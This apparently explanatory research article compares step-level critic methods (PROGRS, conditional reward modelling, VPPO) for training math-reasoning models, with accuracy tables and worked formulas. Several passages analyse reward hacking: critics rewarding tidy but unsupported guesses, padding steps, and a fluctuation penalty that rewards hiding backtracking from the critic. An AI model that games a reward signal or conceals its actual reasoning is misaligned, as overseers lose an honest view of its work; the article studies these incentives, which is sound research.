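In one example of premature confidence from the paper, the problem asks for the largest value of (wx + xy + yz) / (w² + x² + y² + z²) for positive numbers. The model assumed that all four numbers were equal and answered 3/4, but the true maximum is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. The critic gave this tidy but wrong argument a score of 0.736. Subtracting 0.643, the average score of the wrong solutions to that problem, reduced the bonus to 0.093 before weighting.

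The bonus is still positive, so PROGRS rewards this unsupported assumption more than most of the other failures. When every attempt fails, the outcome signal is 0 and only the critic's ranking remains. On the hardest problems, training then favours the wrong solution that the critic ranks highest.

A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with PROGRS solved 74.9% of MATH-500. Training with only an outcome reward gave 68.4% with the same number of attempts per problem and 69.7% with twice as many. Without the subtraction, PROGRS reached 67.8%, so using raw critic scores was again no better than using no critic.

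The subtraction changes what the model learns, which is probably why it works. The subtracted average covers only wrong solutions, which scored 0.56 on average. Without the subtraction, wrong solutions would get a flat bonus of that size, making them more attractive to the model. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues instead describe the subtraction as a way to reduce noise without changing the average direction of training, but that would hold only if the average covered all solutions.

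Correct solutions keep their raw scores, so PROGRS also gives them extra reward. Some of the gain might come from that extra reward alone. A run with a constant bonus for correct answers and no critic would have tested this, but the paper doesn't report one.

The results for a 7-billion-parameter policy were mixed. Compared with one outcome-only run, PROGRS with eight attempts raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 77.3% to 81.5% but lowered it on the 2023 AMC, another American competition, from 66.0% to 57.0%. These comparisons don't account for the computation needed to run the critic, which the researchers say can add substantially to the computation used in training.

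### The penalty on changing scores

PROGRS also penalizes solutions whose scores fluctuate. It divides the steps into groups of three and calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the scores in each group. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, a group's score is

0.4 · μ + 0.6 · μ · exp(−2σ/μ)

and S is the average over the groups. Here is what the formula does to some invented scores:

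| Scores of three steps | Mean | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.9, 0.3, 0.9 (dip and recovery) | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 (steady improvement) | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The penalty applies to rises in the score as well as drops, so a writer who goes wrong and recovers, or who just makes progress, scores lower than one whose steps all look mediocre. An accurate predictor of success should change its score when a writer discovers that an approach has failed or finds a better one, so the formula penalizes honest changes of mind. Unlike the subtraction, the penalty applies in full to correct solutions.

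It also rewards the policy for leaving out the dip. Without the middle step, the third row would score 0.9 instead of 0.47. Of the three methods, PROGRS therefore creates the clearest incentive to hide backtracking.

However, removing the penalty lowered accuracy from 74.9% to 71.8% on MATH-500 and from 59.0% to 50.5% on the AMC, so whatever the penalty discouraged was apparently hurting this model more than helping it. The solutions were short, typically 12 to 18 steps, and the researchers didn't separate real corrections from erratic scoring. The result could be quite different for a reasoning model that depends on changing course.

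### Tying step rewards to the final result

*Linking Process to Outcome* changes the critic itself, using a method called conditional reward modelling. Each step's reward is log(1 − h), where h is the estimated chance of a first error at that step. These rewards add up to the logarithm of the critic's estimated probability that the answer is right, so the total depends on the predicted result and not on how many good-looking steps the policy writes.

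A step can never earn more than 0, so padding can't raise the total as it can when raw scores are added up. Taking logarithms of ordinary scores was not enough, because policies trained that way wrote less and less. Policies trained on 1 − h without the logarithm did the same.

The method defines a step as wrong if the right answer can no longer be reached after it. Taken literally, this makes almost no written step wrong, because a writer can always start again. In practice, the critic learns from *Math-Shepherd*'s lenient rollout labels, so a mistake that one small model could repair can count as correct. This training is more lenient toward detours than the definition suggests, but the critic still does not reward the repair itself.

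This critic, like others that predict success, can reward an unsupported guess. Its effect on hidden backtracking is unknown because the experiments counted reflective words but not unwritten exploration.

### Selection, search and training compared

The same paper tested its critic and an ordinary step critic in all three uses. The table gives accuracy on MATH500. The rows use different policies, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

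| Use | Without a step critic (%) | Ordinary step critic (%) | Conditional critic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing among 128 solutions | 44.8 (majority vote) | 54.6 | 56.6 |
| Beam search with 100 candidates | 60.7 (outcome-trained critic) | 60.1 | 64.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 76.2 (outcome reward) | 71.6 | 77.8 |

The ordinary critic clearly helped in choosing answers, made no real difference in search, and did worse than an outcome reward in training. The conditional critic helped in all three. Combining it with the outcome reward raised the training result to 80.4%, although another method that also used both kinds of reward reached 82.4%.

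An imperfect critic is safest when it only decides which finished answers to check first. Suppose two of eight solutions are right and a reliable test can identify them. Finding a right one takes three tests on average if the order is random, one with a perfect critic, and seven with the worst critic. The critic's ranking can't make the test accept a wrong answer. Without such a test, false positives limit the benefit of adding more solutions.

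Search is riskier, because a discarded branch never reaches the final test. If a search has one promising branch and a 5% chance of discarding it at each of 15 steps, the branch survives only 46% of the time. The final test still stops the program from accepting a wrong answer.

Training is the riskiest use of an imperfect critic, because the policy learns habits from the critic's mistakes and carries them into later problems. An outcome reward limits the damage only if the critic's score can't outweigh it, which VPPO ensures by capping the critic's bonus. Policies trained on a critic's score alone have collapsed. The conditional critic is an exception because it succeeded without an outcome reward, and others should try to reproduce that result.

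### Small models and long reasoning

All the positive training results here come from small open models in the Qwen family, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and from maths problems with known answers. R1 is far larger, with 671 billion parameters, and DeepSeek's verdict was negative. But DeepSeek's report doesn't describe a test of anything like VPPO or PROGRS, which both appeared a year or more later. No one seems to have published a test of any of the three methods on a model of that size.

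The length of the reasoning may matter as much as the size of the model. VPPO's training runs capped each solution at 4,096 tokens, and its one instruction-tuned policy had its thinking mode off. This left little room for the long detours where critics seem least reliable. A useful next test would be to train a reasoning model in thinking mode, both with and without PROGRS's fluctuation penalty, and count how many inserted mistakes it repairs openly, how many silently and how many not at all.
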